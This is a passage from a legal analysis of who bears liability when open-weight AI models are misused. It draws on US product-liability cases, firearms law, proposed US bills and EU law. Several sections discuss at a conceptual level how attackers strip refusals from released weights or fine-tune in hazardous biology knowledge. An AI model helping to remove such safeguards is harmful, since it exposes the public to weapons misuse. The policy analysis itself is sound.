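A hosting company that checks its customers could fill the rental company's role, and the developer might then rely on its decisions about filters. Even the majority's more generous view requires someone who can ask questions and refuse a request, so a public repository that gives the file to anyone who asks could not fill that role.

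The exception also applies only if the buyer can get the safety device. Mistral had none to offer when it released its first model. A developer that tells customers to build their own filter has not offered them optional equipment in the sense of *Scarangella*. OpenAI came closer to offering such equipment with its content classifier, gpt-oss-safeguard.

### AI suppliers in court

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* brought the component theory into an AI case. A mother sued Character Technologies and Google over the death by suicide of her fourteen-year-old son, who had formed an attachment to characters on Character Technologies' chatbot service. O'Neill and Damsky (2025) report in *Testing The Boundaries Of Product Liability For AI Products* that a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims in May 2025. The judge found it plausible that the chatbot was a product, and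 allowed the claims against Google to go forward on the theory that it had supplied a component. O'Neill and Damsky describe Google as a supplier of cloud infrastructure and investment.

The ruling on products covered defects in the app, not the ideas or expressions in it, and that limit matters for open weights. A plaintiff could fairly easily classify a missing age check as a defect. An answer about a pathogen is harder to classify because the harm comes from the content of the text, although the plaintiff could argue that the defect lies in how the developer trained the model.

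At that stage the judge had to assume the mother's allegations were true, so the ruling did not establish that the chatbot was defective or that Google was at fault. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and no jury considered either question. *Garcia* therefore shows only that a component claim against an AI supplier can survive a first challenge.

Google was also much closer to Character Technologies than an open-weight developer is to most of the people who use its models. This distance helps the developer under the second part of section 5, since it cannot have substantially participated in designing a product it has never heard of. But the rule also discourages developers from working closely with downstream companies on their safeguards, because doing so carries more legal risk than publishing the model and having no further involvement. The protection for ordinary technical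 advice reduces this added risk but does not remove it. A developer with no further involvement is still liable if the model itself is defective.

*AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Tort Law*, looks to the law on components and raw materials for a way to divide responsibility. It separates the life of an AI system into programming, fine-tuning and implementation, with different companies often responsible for each. Its argument is that courts should consider several factors together:

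- how much expertise each company has compared with the others;
- when in the system's life safety measures would be most efficient;
- where and how someone deployed the system;
- whether the supplier should have foreseen the particular use and risk;
- how much each company contributed to the harm.

Under these factors, responsibility would vary by safeguard. A hospital knows its patients, so it should usually choose the filter for its own chatbot. The original developer chose the training data, and nobody downstream can filter it before the main training. The factors therefore mostly favour holding the original developer responsible for hazardous biology, and the hospital responsible for a badly worded answer about visiting hours.

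Mozilla (2025) published a report by the law professor Beatriz Botero Arcila, mainly about the European Union. She proposes that companies along the AI supply chain share liability when a victim can show fault, with rules that make evidence easier to obtain and lighten or shift the burden of proof. She would keep stricter liability for some cases. Under her proposal, a careless adopter and a careless developer could both have to pay, whereas the downstream-safeguard defence tends to rest on the assumption that blaming one clears the other.

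The component-parts rule works best when a court can tell whose part failed, which is hard to prove with AI systems. An engineer can remove a truck's seat and test it separately. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) finds that AI supply chains lack the modularity that would let people easily isolate and correct a failure. Fine-tuning makes this worse because it changes the component itself. If a fine-tuned model gives dangerous help, the knowledge may have come from the original training, the new data or both.

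### Unfinished weapons

A legislature can also treat an unfinished product as the finished one. The US Gun Control Act of 1968 covers weapons that "may readily be converted" to fire, as well as the frame or receiver, the part that holds a gun's firing mechanism. In 2022, federal regulators issued a rule applying the Act to some kits for making guns at home and some partly finished frames. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), makers and sellers of these products argued before the US Supreme Court that a box of parts was not a weapon.

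The Court rejected a challenge to the whole rule by seven votes to two. Its main example was a kit with all the parts of a pistol, which a beginner had turned into a working gun in 21 minutes with common tools. The Court did not decide that the rule covered every kit or piece of metal, and left open that some might need too much work to count. Sellers of covered products had to have a licence, mark each product with a serial number and run background checks.

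The component-parts rule in Section 5 determines who pays after a finished product has hurt someone, and it exempts the supplier of a sound part because another company designed the whole product. The Gun Control Act has a different purpose. It imposes duties on the seller before anyone has been hurt, and a seller cannot avoid them by leaving the last twenty minutes of work to the customer.

*VanDerStok* interpreted the wording of one firearms statute and gives courts no authority to treat model weights as weapons. The Act does not cover every steel bar, even though someone with enough skill and time could make one into a gun. A legislature that wanted a similar rule for models would have to say how much work a released file could require before dangerous use and still be covered. For the refusal-only model, that work is removing the refusals, and once someone has done this and shared the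 modified model, others can use it without knowing how to remove them.

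## Changes made by others after release

Someone who removes a model's refusals has changed the product, and American law gives manufacturers a defence when another person's change makes a product dangerous. The fourth premise of the downstream-safeguard defence, which blames the harm on whoever omits or removes the safeguards, resembles this rule. New York's generous version of the rule once protected a manufacturer even though its staff had seen a customer's altered machines running before they sold that customer another one.

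### When the change happened

The 1965 Restatement made a seller strictly liable only if the seller expected the product to reach the user without substantial change and the product did so. The 1998 Restatement reaches a similar result through Section 2, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Products Liability*, under which the test is whether a product was defective "at the time of sale or distribution". A danger already present at that time still counts as the seller's defect, even though one that somebody else adds later does not.

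The first user of an open-weight model receives it unchanged, so the defence doesn't cover harm they do with the unmodified model. It becomes relevant when they fine-tune the model or pass an altered copy to someone else.

### A hole in the safety gate

In 1971, a plastic-moulding machine closed on the hand of Gerald Robinson, a 17-year-old who had worked at Plastic Jewel Parts for about three weeks. The machine's manufacturer, Reed-Prentice, had covered the moulding area with a gate and wired the machine not to run while the gate was open. But Plastic Jewel moulded beads onto a continuous nylon cord, which it could not do with the gate closed, so it cut a hole of about 6 by 14 inches in the gate's window. The machine could then run with a hand inside.

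Reed-Prentice knew about this because its representatives had visited the factory before the sale and seen identical machines with the same hole. In a letter, the company refused to change its design and complained that Plastic Jewel was defeating the safety features. A jury put 40% of the responsibility on Reed-Prentice.

New York's highest court dismissed the case. Chief Judge Cooke's opinion in *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co* (1980) held that a manufacturer must design a product that is safe when sold, but not one that is impossible to abuse. The manufacturer is not responsible if a third party destroys a key safety feature, "however foreseeable that modification may have been". The rule applied to negligence as well as strict liability.

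Judge Fuchsberg dissented. Robinson's machine was the fourth that Plastic Jewel had bought, and the company had cut the same hole in the other three. An expert had testified that $200 two-hand controls would have made the $28,000 machine safe for stringing beads. Fuchsberg thought Reed-Prentice was negligent to sell the machine at all to a customer it knew would misuse it.

Courts elsewhere have been less forgiving. In *Brown v. U.S. Stove Co* (1984), the Supreme Court of New Jersey criticised decisions like *Robinson* for disregarding whether the alteration was foreseeable, and a Massachusetts appeals court said the following year that liability there depends on reasonable foreseeability. *Foreseeability and the Erosion of the Material Alteration Defense* (Wilensky, Schaerf and Kelly, 2014) describes New York's defence as having been "fairly absolute", unlike that of many other states. A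 developer relying on *Robinson* would therefore have a stronger defence in New York than in many other states.

### A guard designed to come off

Six years later, the New York Court of Appeals heard another case, *Lopez v. Precision Papers, Inc.* (1986), about a forklift with an overhead guard that users could detach. The court let the injured worker's claim go to trial. The judges contrasted detaching a removable guard with cutting a hole in a gate, and pointed to evidence that the manufacturer had "purposefully manufactured" the forklift to permit its use without the guard.

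A dissenting opinion in the lower court case, also called *Lopez v. Precision Papers, Inc*, describes the worker's theory that the manufacturer had made the guard removable to make the forklift more versatile, and should have foreseen that someone would forget to put it back. Under this theory, the manufacturer could have added an interlock to stop the lift from rising above the operator's head while the guard was off.

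*Lopez* established only that a jury could consider this theory, and other states may not accept it. FindLaw describes a Texas case in which a jury awarded about $12 million to a man hurt in a Caterpillar loader with removable roll-over protection. The state's supreme court overturned the award.

### A shield that kept breaking

New York narrowed the *Robinson* defence in a case about a post-hole digger. Jessica Bowers, who was 16, lost an arm when her jacket caught on a bolt in the digger's rotating driveline. A plastic shield had covered the bolt, but the owner, a grape farmer, had removed it after it broke repeatedly. He did not buy a $40 replacement because he expected it to break too. The jury awarded about $8.8 million and assigned the farmer 30% of the fault.

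Judge Abdus-Salaam's opinion in *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc* (2014) upheld the verdict against the companies that had distributed and sold the digger. It held that a manufacturer does not automatically escape liability when someone removes a safety feature, if the feature was badly designed. The digger's shield sometimes hit the ground during digging, and nobody had tested whether it could withstand that. The dissenting judge thought this left little of *Robinson*, since the farmer had ignored large warning labels. But the majority said it was keeping the rule that a manufacturer is not liable when someone deliberately destroys a safety feature, however foreseeable the destruction was.

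*Hoover* is a good analogy for AI models whose refusals wear away during ordinary fine-tuning, much as the shield wore away during ordinary digging. A developer that never tested for this would have a weak case for blaming the company that fine-tuned the model.

The verdict in *Hoover* also rested on a second defect. Bowers's expert testified that the manufacturer could have used a smooth collar in place of the protruding bolt, and the court agreed that the jury could find the bolt defective by itself. Without a bolt to catch a jacket, losing the shield would have mattered much less. A plaintiff could make the same argument about hazardous biology knowledge in a model's weights. Refusals cover that knowledge as the shield covered the bolt, while filtering the training data would remove the knowledge itself.

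### Which case fits open weights

The company that released the refusal-only model would naturally cite *Robinson*. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and an attacker removed that training even though the licence may forbid doing so. The refusals were easy to remove, but that might not hurt the company's case much, since cutting a window in the gate in *Robinson* was not hard either.

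But *Lopez* is the better comparison for most open-weight releases. Reed-Prentice sold a machine with a fixed design and objected when its customer changed it. An open-weight developer publishes the weights partly so that others can change them, and usually advertises this as a benefit. Modifiable weights, like the removable guard in *Lopez*, make the product more versatile but also easier to use without protection.

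The company could answer that inviting people to adapt a model is different from inviting them to remove its refusals. The forklift's guard was designed to come off, whereas a model's refusals can be removed because nobody knows how to publish weights that people can fine-tune only for good purposes. This argument is fair, and a jury might accept it. It would be more convincing from a developer that had tried to make its safeguards durable than from one that had praised the freedom to remove them. Mistral could not have used it for its first release, which had no moderation to remove.

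A developer that won on this point would still face the argument that the hazardous knowledge behind the model's refusals, like the bolt under the shield, was a defect from the start.

### Warning people who receive an altered product

Luis Liriano, also 17, lost his hand in a meat grinder at a grocery store in 1993, a week into the job. Hobart had sold the grinder by 1961 with a guard riveted in place, but the store had removed the guard. Hobart began putting warnings against removal on new grinders in 1962, so this one had none, and later learned that other buyers were removing their guards.

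*Robinson* barred a claim about the grinder's design, but in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp.* (1998) the New York Court of Appeals held that a claim for failure to warn could still succeed. It reasoned that the arguments against making manufacturers design for every later alteration are weaker when the duty is only to warn. A federal appeals court then upheld the verdict against Hobart, explaining that even if everyone knows meat grinders are dangerous, a worker may not know that a guard exists and that he should use the grinder only with it.

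The jury had put 5% of the responsibility on Hobart and 95% on the store, and a second jury later held Liriano himself one-third responsible. Bowbeer and Killoran (1999), in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp*, think even 5% was unjustified. They note that Liriano could not read English and that another label, telling users to keep their fingers out, had gone missing before the accident. Bowbeer was a lawyer for the manufacturer 3M, but the criticism is good, since there was little reason to think one more label would have saved his hand.

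With AI, Liriano's counterpart is someone who unknowingly receives an altered model. Suppose a school downloads a popular variant of the refusal-only model for its pupils, unaware that the variant's maker had removed the refusals. The original developer could say on its download page that such copies exist and explain how to check that a file is the original. In *Scardefield v. Telsmith, Inc.* (1999), a New York appeals court confined *Liriano* to its facts, stressing that Hobart knew users were routinely removing the guards. Open-weight developers also know that users routinely remove refusals, because people publish the altered models openly.

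The warning might protect the school, but *Liriano* gives an attacker's victims very little.

### When an attacker's crime breaks the chain

A careless developer may still argue that the attacker's crime was a superseding cause, a later act so independent that the law holds only the later actor responsible. Courts generally ask whether the act was one of the risks that made the earlier conduct careless. A caretaker who leaves a building unlocked overnight cannot avoid blame by pointing out that burglary is a crime, because the risk of burglary made it careless to leave the door unlocked.

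Fuchsberg used similar reasoning in his *Robinson* dissent. His oldest example was an 1816 English case in which a boy fired a loaded gun the defendant had given him. He also cited a company that supplied chemicals to a firecracker-kit maker even though it knew the maker was selling the kits against a court order. As he described the case, the illegal sales did not protect the chemical company from liability to people the firecrackers injured.

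This makes superseding cause a weak defence for the developer of the refusal-only model. If the developer should have been careful because someone might strip the refusals and seek help with a weapon, that person's crime is the event the developer should have guarded against. The defence would be stronger if the attacker had used the model in a way nobody could reasonably have anticipated.

The developer has a stronger argument that it owed the victim no duty, a question the court decides at an earlier stage. In Fuchsberg's examples, the supplier knew something alarming about a particular recipient. A developer whose model has millions of downloads can be almost sure that some recipients are dangerous, but doesn't know which ones. In *Hamilton v. Beretta U.S.A. Corp.* (2001), New York's highest court refused to hold handgun manufacturers liable to shooting victims for careless marketing.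 A later decision, *Kingsley v. Price*, quotes the warning in *Hamilton* that courts should limit the legal consequences of wrongs "to a controllable degree".

A court could take the same view of open weights. But a handgun that could not shoot anyone would be useless, whereas a general-purpose model without expert knowledge of pathogens would still suit most of its users. The victim of a biological attack could therefore criticise the model's design as well as its distribution.

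### Removing a safeguard and adding a capability

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) points out that people who modify a model can increase its risk by making it more capable as well as by removing its safeguards, and this should affect who is to blame.

Suppose a man downloads the refusal-only model, removes its refusals, and uses its expert help with a pathogen to carry out an attack. He changed which questions the model answers, but all the knowledge in those answers came from the company's training. He is responsible for the attack, and the company is responsible for releasing that expertise when it knew people could remove the refusals. The company can justify this only if the release was reasonable despite that knowledge.

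Suppose a private laboratory trains the research base model, which was poor at biology, on its own unpublished virology data. The model becomes good at biology, and an employee uses it to plan an attack. The university contributed a general ability to handle language, which the laboratory could have got from many other models, and the dangerous ability came from the laboratory's data. The university could foresee that somebody might train the model on dangerous data, but only in the sense that a van manufacturer can foresee that somebody might use a van to carry a bomb. Nothing was wrong with the model at release, so the university should win under either Restatement.

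Many real cases will fall between these two. Williams and colleagues cite research by Davidson and others on ways to improve a finished model. Most of the techniques raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A developer that publishes a model just short of a dangerous level should therefore expect someone to raise it to that level. It makes little sense to call a capability wholly new if an ordinary round of further training would produce it.

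The dividing line could be what an attacker could extract from the weights at release. If an attacker with the resources the developer should have expected could get dangerous help from them, the danger was substantially there already. If he also needed rare data or expertise of his own, he bears more of the responsibility. This gives a developer another reason to filter its training data. Someone who restores hazardous biology to a filtered model has to supply the missing material, so he looks much more like the laboratory than the man who only removed refusals.

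### Three legislative answers

California's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September, would have assigned responsibility for a fine-tuned model according to the computing power used to fine-tune it. The bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of over $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. Below that threshold, the modified version would have counted as a derivative of the original, and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care to keep it from causing or materially enabling catastrophic harm.

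Removing refusals costs far less than $10 million, so the developer of a covered model would still have had duties for copies with the refusals removed. That is the right result for the man with the pathogen. But the threshold measured spending rather than danger. If the laboratory had started from a covered model and spent $1 million teaching it virology, the law would still have treated the result as a derivative of the original developer's model. The developer would have owed only reasonable care, which would have made this less harsh.

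The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue their developers. A company that deploys another developer's system could face a developer's liability if it substantially modified that system. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and remains a proposal. It will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

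The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for state legislatures published in July 2026, deals most directly with open weights. It treats the developer of a frontier model as its manufacturer unless a third party substantially altered the model and the alteration proximately caused the harm. The developer must prove both. An alteration counts only if it changed the model's capabilities, behaviour or risks in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen. Routine fine-tuning does not count, nor does a modification that the developer "knew or should have known the release would enable".

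Under this wording, the man's removal of the refusals would not relieve the company of any responsibility, since every serious developer knows that releasing weights makes such removal possible. *Robinson* would also be decided the other way, because Reed-Prentice knew exactly what Plastic Jewel did to its gates.

The laboratory's case is harder to predict. The university knew that releasing the weights would let people fine-tune them, and a court could read the exclusion as covering every kind of fine-tuning. That reading would leave almost nothing of the defence for open models. A narrower reading, under which the developer must have had reason to expect this particular kind of change, would protect the university and fits the rest of the definition better. The bill covers only models capable of serious harm, which should exclude the research base model as released. But it also counts the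 developer of a base model as a manufacturer of a more dangerous model derived from it. The drafters should make clear that this provision does not apply to the developer of a harmless base model.

### Whether open developers would become insurers

Open-weight developers can object that a rule like this makes them insure the public against harm caused by strangers. They cannot choose who downloads a model, monitor what people do with it or stop them. Cooke raised the same concern in *Robinson*, writing that requiring manufacturers to answer for foreseeable abuse would amount to absolute liability for all injuries related to their products.

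The reply is that a developer can lose one defence and still win the case. Under the model bill, an injured person still has to show that the model was defective and that the defect was a proximate cause of the harm, whereas an insurer pays whether or not its customer did anything wrong. A developer that had filtered out the hazardous material, tested the model with its safeguards removed and found little danger would have a strong defence even if an attacker later did something awful with it.

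That reply works for the alteration clause but less well for some of the bill's other provisions. In deciding whether a model is defective, courts would have to consider whether it allowed a person to intervene in its operation, and whether the developer monitored use and could withdraw the model. No open-weight developer can do these things for copies on other people's computers. Under the bill, access controls should be appropriate to a model's risks, and the list of factors leaves courts some discretion. But a jury could easily read the list as a description of hosted models and find every capable open model defective.

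Joint and several liability strengthens the objection. The bill would let a victim collect the full award from any defendant whose conduct was a proximate cause, and that defendant would then have to recover the other defendants' shares from them. If a court put 5% of the fault on the developer and 95% on an attacker with no money, the developer could have to pay the full award. There is a case for this, since otherwise the victim bears the loss, but it makes the developer something like an insurer for the attacker's share.

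The bill would also apply to harm after it takes effect, regardless of when the model was released. The prospect of liability can make developers more careful about their next release, but not about weights they already published in 2025. The insurance objection seems right for those older models, and legislators could answer it by limiting the bill to later releases.

### Giving control away

In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), a post on his site dri.es, Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source web-publishing project Drupal, says he thinks each party should answer for the decisions it controls. Model developers control training, testing and release, product builders control what a system can access and do, and users control deliberate misuse. Someone who runs a fraudulent website on Drupal is responsible for the fraud, and the Drupal project is not responsible merely because the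 site uses its code.

This principle works well for most software harm. If a company lets an AI agent delete files without asking anyone, the company chose those permissions and should answer for the deletions. The principle is harder to apply to a developer that chose to give up control. If responsibility depended on who had control when the harm occurred, a developer could reduce its responsibility by publishing the weights. A company that kept its model on its own servers and watched for abuse would carry more responsibility than one that released the same model to everybody.

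Buytaert avoids most of this problem because he treats release as a decision the developer controls. He accepts that a developer cannot really undo publication, and that with a model capable of greatly helping someone cause a catastrophe, the decision to publish might be the final chance to prevent it. Cooke made a related point even while ruling for Reed-Prentice, writing that if a defect arose while the manufacturer had the product, it does not matter who controlled the product at the time of the accident.

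One of Buytaert's own comparisons supports holding the developer responsible. He notes that many states can hold a bar liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. The bar does not control the car, but it did control whether to pour the drink. Unlike a bartender, the developer of an open model cannot see who is using it. That is a reason to be lenient with the developers of most models, but it is also a reason not to release a model to everyone if it would be very dangerous in the wrong hands.

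He nevertheless proposes blocking a release only when there is clear evidence that it would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had reached that level, but he thought one eventually would. A developer may have been careless even when the evidence falls well short of justifying a government ban, so passing his test should not decide a lawsuit.

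### Liability for the person who fine-tunes

People who alter a model should bear some responsibility, even if its developer remains responsible too. Leyi Zhang (2026) argues in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning* that the law wrongly treats fine-tuning as ordinary use. Zhang calls fine-tuning "capability reconfiguration" because it changes a model's limits and risks instead of just using abilities the model already has. The proposal would base liability on what the fine-tuner could control and impose a duty of care throughout the fine-tuning process. It would also set separate liability rules for training data, hold fine-tuners to an objective standard of foreseeability when they expand a model's capabilities, and require them to disclose risks and keep records.

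Describing whoever modifies a model as the author of a new one fits the private laboratory, which chose the data and was the only party able to test the result. It also fits a start-up that accidentally weakens the refusals while fine-tuning a model for its customers. It fits less well when someone deliberately removes refusals, because he is mostly gaining access to abilities that the original developer put there. Calling him the author would understate the developer's responsibility.

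Enforcement is the larger difficulty. Record-keeping duties would help a court work out what went wrong at the start-up, but an anonymous person who posts a model stripped of its safeguards will not keep records. Zhang thinks the EU's AI Act has begun to move toward liability for people who modify models through its rules on substantial modification, and that China's rules on generative AI provide a basis for such liability but do not yet specify how to assign it.

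Williams and colleagues were more cautious about regulating downstream developers directly. They counted thousands of these developers, many of them small, and worried that broad duties would drive some out of business. They also found surprisingly few verified cases in which a modified model had caused concrete harm, perhaps because harm is so hard to trace to a modification. If regulation proves necessary, they suggest limiting it to developers who knowingly make significant changes to the safeguards of an already regulated model, or who have other reason to think they have made the model unacceptably dangerous. Those developers would have to register and show that the risk was acceptable or that they had dealt with it.

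A law-abiding company might do this, but someone who removed the safeguards to commit a crime would not. Williams and colleagues expect that rules on the original developers will be necessary. They want those rules to require developers to consider likely modifications before release, but they acknowledge that many possible duties, such as monitoring what people do with a model, would be impractical for open weights.

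## What statutes ask of a developer at the moment of release

Some duties on original developers already apply at release. The European Union has the most detailed rules, while the United States relies on a voluntary federal review and on disclosure laws in a few states. How far these rules support the downstream-safeguard defence depends on whether they apply to the model as released or as others are expected to finish it, and on whether publishing the weights openly reduces the developer's duties.

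### Free and commercial software under the Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), lets people claim compensation for injuries, and for some damage to property and data, without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It covers products first supplied in the EU after 8 December 2026. Models published earlier, such as Mistral 7B and gpt-oss, remain covered by a 1985 directive that left the meaning of "product" uncertain for new technologies.

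The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), cited here in the text prepared for signature, treats software as a product. Under its preamble, AI systems are an example of such software, and courts should treat their developers as manufacturers. The preamble excludes information, including e-books, media files and "the mere source code of software". A developer could argue that a file of 116.8 billion numbers is information too, but this seems weak, because people download weights to run them, and lawmakers were concerned that software can cause damage "through its execution". The argument is stronger against a claim about a single dangerous answer, where the harm comes from the content of the text.

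The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a university that posts the research base model for other researchers should be exempt. But a company can supply a product commercially without charging for it. If the company behind the refusal-only model released it to attract customers to a paid service, a court could well call that commercial. The company would reply that lawmakers did not regard posting open software on a public repository as commercial in itself, and that their only examples of commercial supply were charging a price and collecting personal data. The company would also have to show that the model is open-source software, which is doubtful for a developer that withholds much of its code.

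When a business builds exempt software into a commercial product, the business can be liable for the software's defects, but the original author cannot. A pharmacy chain that used the university's model would be liable for its defects. This resembles the downstream-safeguard defence, but the university avoids liability because it never entered the market, whether or not it had reason to expect the pharmacy to add safeguards.

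### Foreseeable use and crime

A product is defective under the Directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts assess the product as it was when it went on the market or, if the manufacturer kept control of it, when that control ended. They therefore start with an open-weight model as it was released.

A developer might still argue that later safeguards should count, because courts also consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with the one being assessed, and a filter could be such a product. The argument might work for a model supplied only to companies that always install a filter, but a developer who publishes weights openly can also expect some people to run them without one. Advising users to add a filter would not be enough either, since lawmakers wrote that warnings cannot make an otherwise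 defective product safe.

Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some misuse. Lawmakers' examples were a machine operator losing concentration and the behaviour of children. But in explaining when a court should presume a defect after an obvious malfunction, they limited foreseeable use to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", which excludes planning a biological attack. A court might not apply that limit to the whole Directive, but it gives developers a stronger defence against claims of deliberate misuse than most American courts would accept.

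However, a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce a manufacturer's liability for a defective product. The European Union gives the example of a hacker who exploits a security weakness in the product. Someone attacked with the help of the refusal-only model has a harder case. He must first show that the public is entitled to expect a model that criminals cannot easily turn into an expert assistant, and the Directive does not settle whether the public is entitled to expect this.

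The claimant might do better by showing that the developer broke a safety law. Courts presume a defect when a product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. They would have to decide whether the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models count as such requirements. Under the Directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and they cannot claim for property used exclusively for work. A hospital could not claim for its disabled network, but a patient injured as a result might have a claim.

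### Defects that appear after release

A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. It cannot use this defence if the defect was caused by software, missing safety updates or substantial modifications within its control. A manufacturer has control if it authorises or consents to a modification, or if it can supply updates.

The provider of a hosted model clearly keeps control of it, while an open-weight developer can publish a new version but cannot install it on anyone's computer. Lawmakers accepted that a manufacturer should not be liable when a product's owner fails to install a safety update, and they said that the Directive creates no duty to supply updates. A developer that gives up control may therefore have less responsibility for later defects than one that keeps it, a perverse result that Buytaert's principle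 also produces.

An open licence that lets everyone modify the weights could undo that advantage, because a claimant could argue that the developer consented to all modifications and so kept them all within its control. Lawmakers wrote that a manufacturer does not consent to a third party's add-on merely by making it technically possible or failing to prohibit it, but express permission to modify goes further. Even so, a court may be reluctant to hold a developer responsible for thousands of derivatives it has never seen.

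None of this helps much if the hazard was in the weights from the start. When someone strips the refusals from the refusal-only model, the company will say that the defect is their absence, and that the model had them when it was released. The injured person will say that the defect is expert knowledge of pathogens behind easily removed refusals, which was already present at release. The company could not plead ignorance, because that defence requires proof that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, and developers and researchers have described this one in public for years.

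The company could not rely on its licence either, since no contract can limit its liability to an injured person under the Directive. That liability normally lasts ten years after the product goes on the market.

### Who becomes the manufacturer after a modification

A person who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes a manufacturer too. Product safety law decides what counts as substantial. If it sets no threshold, the European Union's Directive supplies a test with two conditions:

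1. The modification changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
2. It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the existing one or increases the risk.

Oddly, the first condition would make it easier for an open-weight developer to pass responsibility to a modifier if the developer had never considered harmful fine-tuning. OpenAI studied in detail what would happen if someone fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm. If the fallback test applied to a model released with a similar assessment, removing its refusals would arguably not be a substantial modification, because the developer had foreseen it. It is reasonable to deny developers an excuse based on changes they expected, but a court should ask what a competent assessment would have foreseen, so that it doesn't reward developers for failing to assess the risk.

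The modifier must also be acting commercially. This covers a start-up that fine-tunes a model and sells access to it, but not an anonymous hobbyist who posts a model stripped of its safeguards for free, or an attacker who alters a copy for his own use. The hobbyist and the attacker could still face claims or prosecution under national law, but the Directive would not make either liable as a manufacturer. Even the start-up has a defence if the defect lies in a part of the product that its modification did not affect. If the start-up and the original developer are both liable, the injured person can recover the full amount from either.

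### Purpose and openness in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties before any harm occurs. It covers companies that supply the EU market wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so American and Chinese developers cannot avoid it by releasing models from their own countries. It has separate rules for AI systems, such as finished chatbots, and for the general-purpose models inside them.

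For an AI system, the "intended purpose" is the use the provider describes in its instructions, marketing and technical documentation. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside that purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems, such as some used in medicine or hiring, have to manage the risks of both. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start of those duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for some systems, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for others.

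The same regulation rewrote the rules for a company that turns someone else's system into a high-risk one. That company replaces the original provider as the provider of that particular system. The original provider must still hand over documentation, disclose known limitations and give technical access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody should change its system into a high-risk one. Of all the EU's rules, this exemption comes closest to the downstream-safeguard defence, because a sentence in the documentation can relieve the original provider of a duty. The exemption works only because an identifiable company then takes on the safety duties, which an anonymous downloader never does.

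The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Developers who release a model openly are exempt from some of the paperwork, but only if the model does not pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for serious large-scale risks from the most capable models.

| Duty | Closed model without systemic risk | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
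|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare technical documentation for regulators and downstream companies | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |

A developer in the last column has to assess and reduce the risks itself and cannot leave this to whoever builds on the model. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice offers a way to comply. Özcan and colleagues note that the Code steers developers towards adding safeguards before release, documenting the model clearly and telling downstream users about the risks, because developers can hardly monitor open weights afterwards. Mistral has reportedly committed to the Code.

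The weak point is how the Act classifies models as systemic risks, which it presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations. An H100 chip performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used in training, so the 2.1 million chip-hours spent on gpt-oss-120b come to no more than about 7.6 × 10^24 operations. That estimate puts the model below the threshold, even though OpenAI found that a modified copy roughly matched o3 on several biology tests. The Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk, but until it does, the Act does not require a developer who releases it openly to test for these risks.

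### The compute test for people who modify models

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover the open-source exemption and when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. They are not binding, but according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), the Commission will base its enforcement on them. SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025) reports that a model is general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, images or video. A small research base model could fall below even that compute threshold.

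Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Their duties then cover only the modification. A third is a very large amount of fine-tuning. In *Deep Ignorance*, the original training used 550 billion tokens, and the longest attempt to restore hazardous knowledge used about 300 million. For a model of fixed size, computing grows roughly in line with tokens, so that attempt took about 0.05% of the original computing and would have had to be some 600 times longer to reach a third.

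The threshold spares thousands of small companies from duties designed for large developers. But it has the same flaw as the spending threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047: the cost of a modification is a poor measure of its danger. Someone who removes a model's refusals, or a laboratory that teaches it virology, would normally stay far below the threshold.

In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker, a law professor, and Holweg, a professor of operations management, propose keeping a compute threshold but adding "consequence scanning", a check of whether a modification introduces a new risk or worsens an existing one. Under this test, the laboratory's virology training could count as substantial however little compute it used. Hacker and Holweg also want anyone who becomes a new provider under the AI Act to become a new manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive. Courts would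 then have a common threshold and would not need to decide what the original developer foresaw.

Hacker and Holweg's proposal is better than a compute test alone, although it would be harder for small companies to follow, because they would have to judge the consequences of each change instead of adding up the compute they used. Hacker and Holweg suggest simpler compliance for small businesses but would leave those businesses' liability unchanged.

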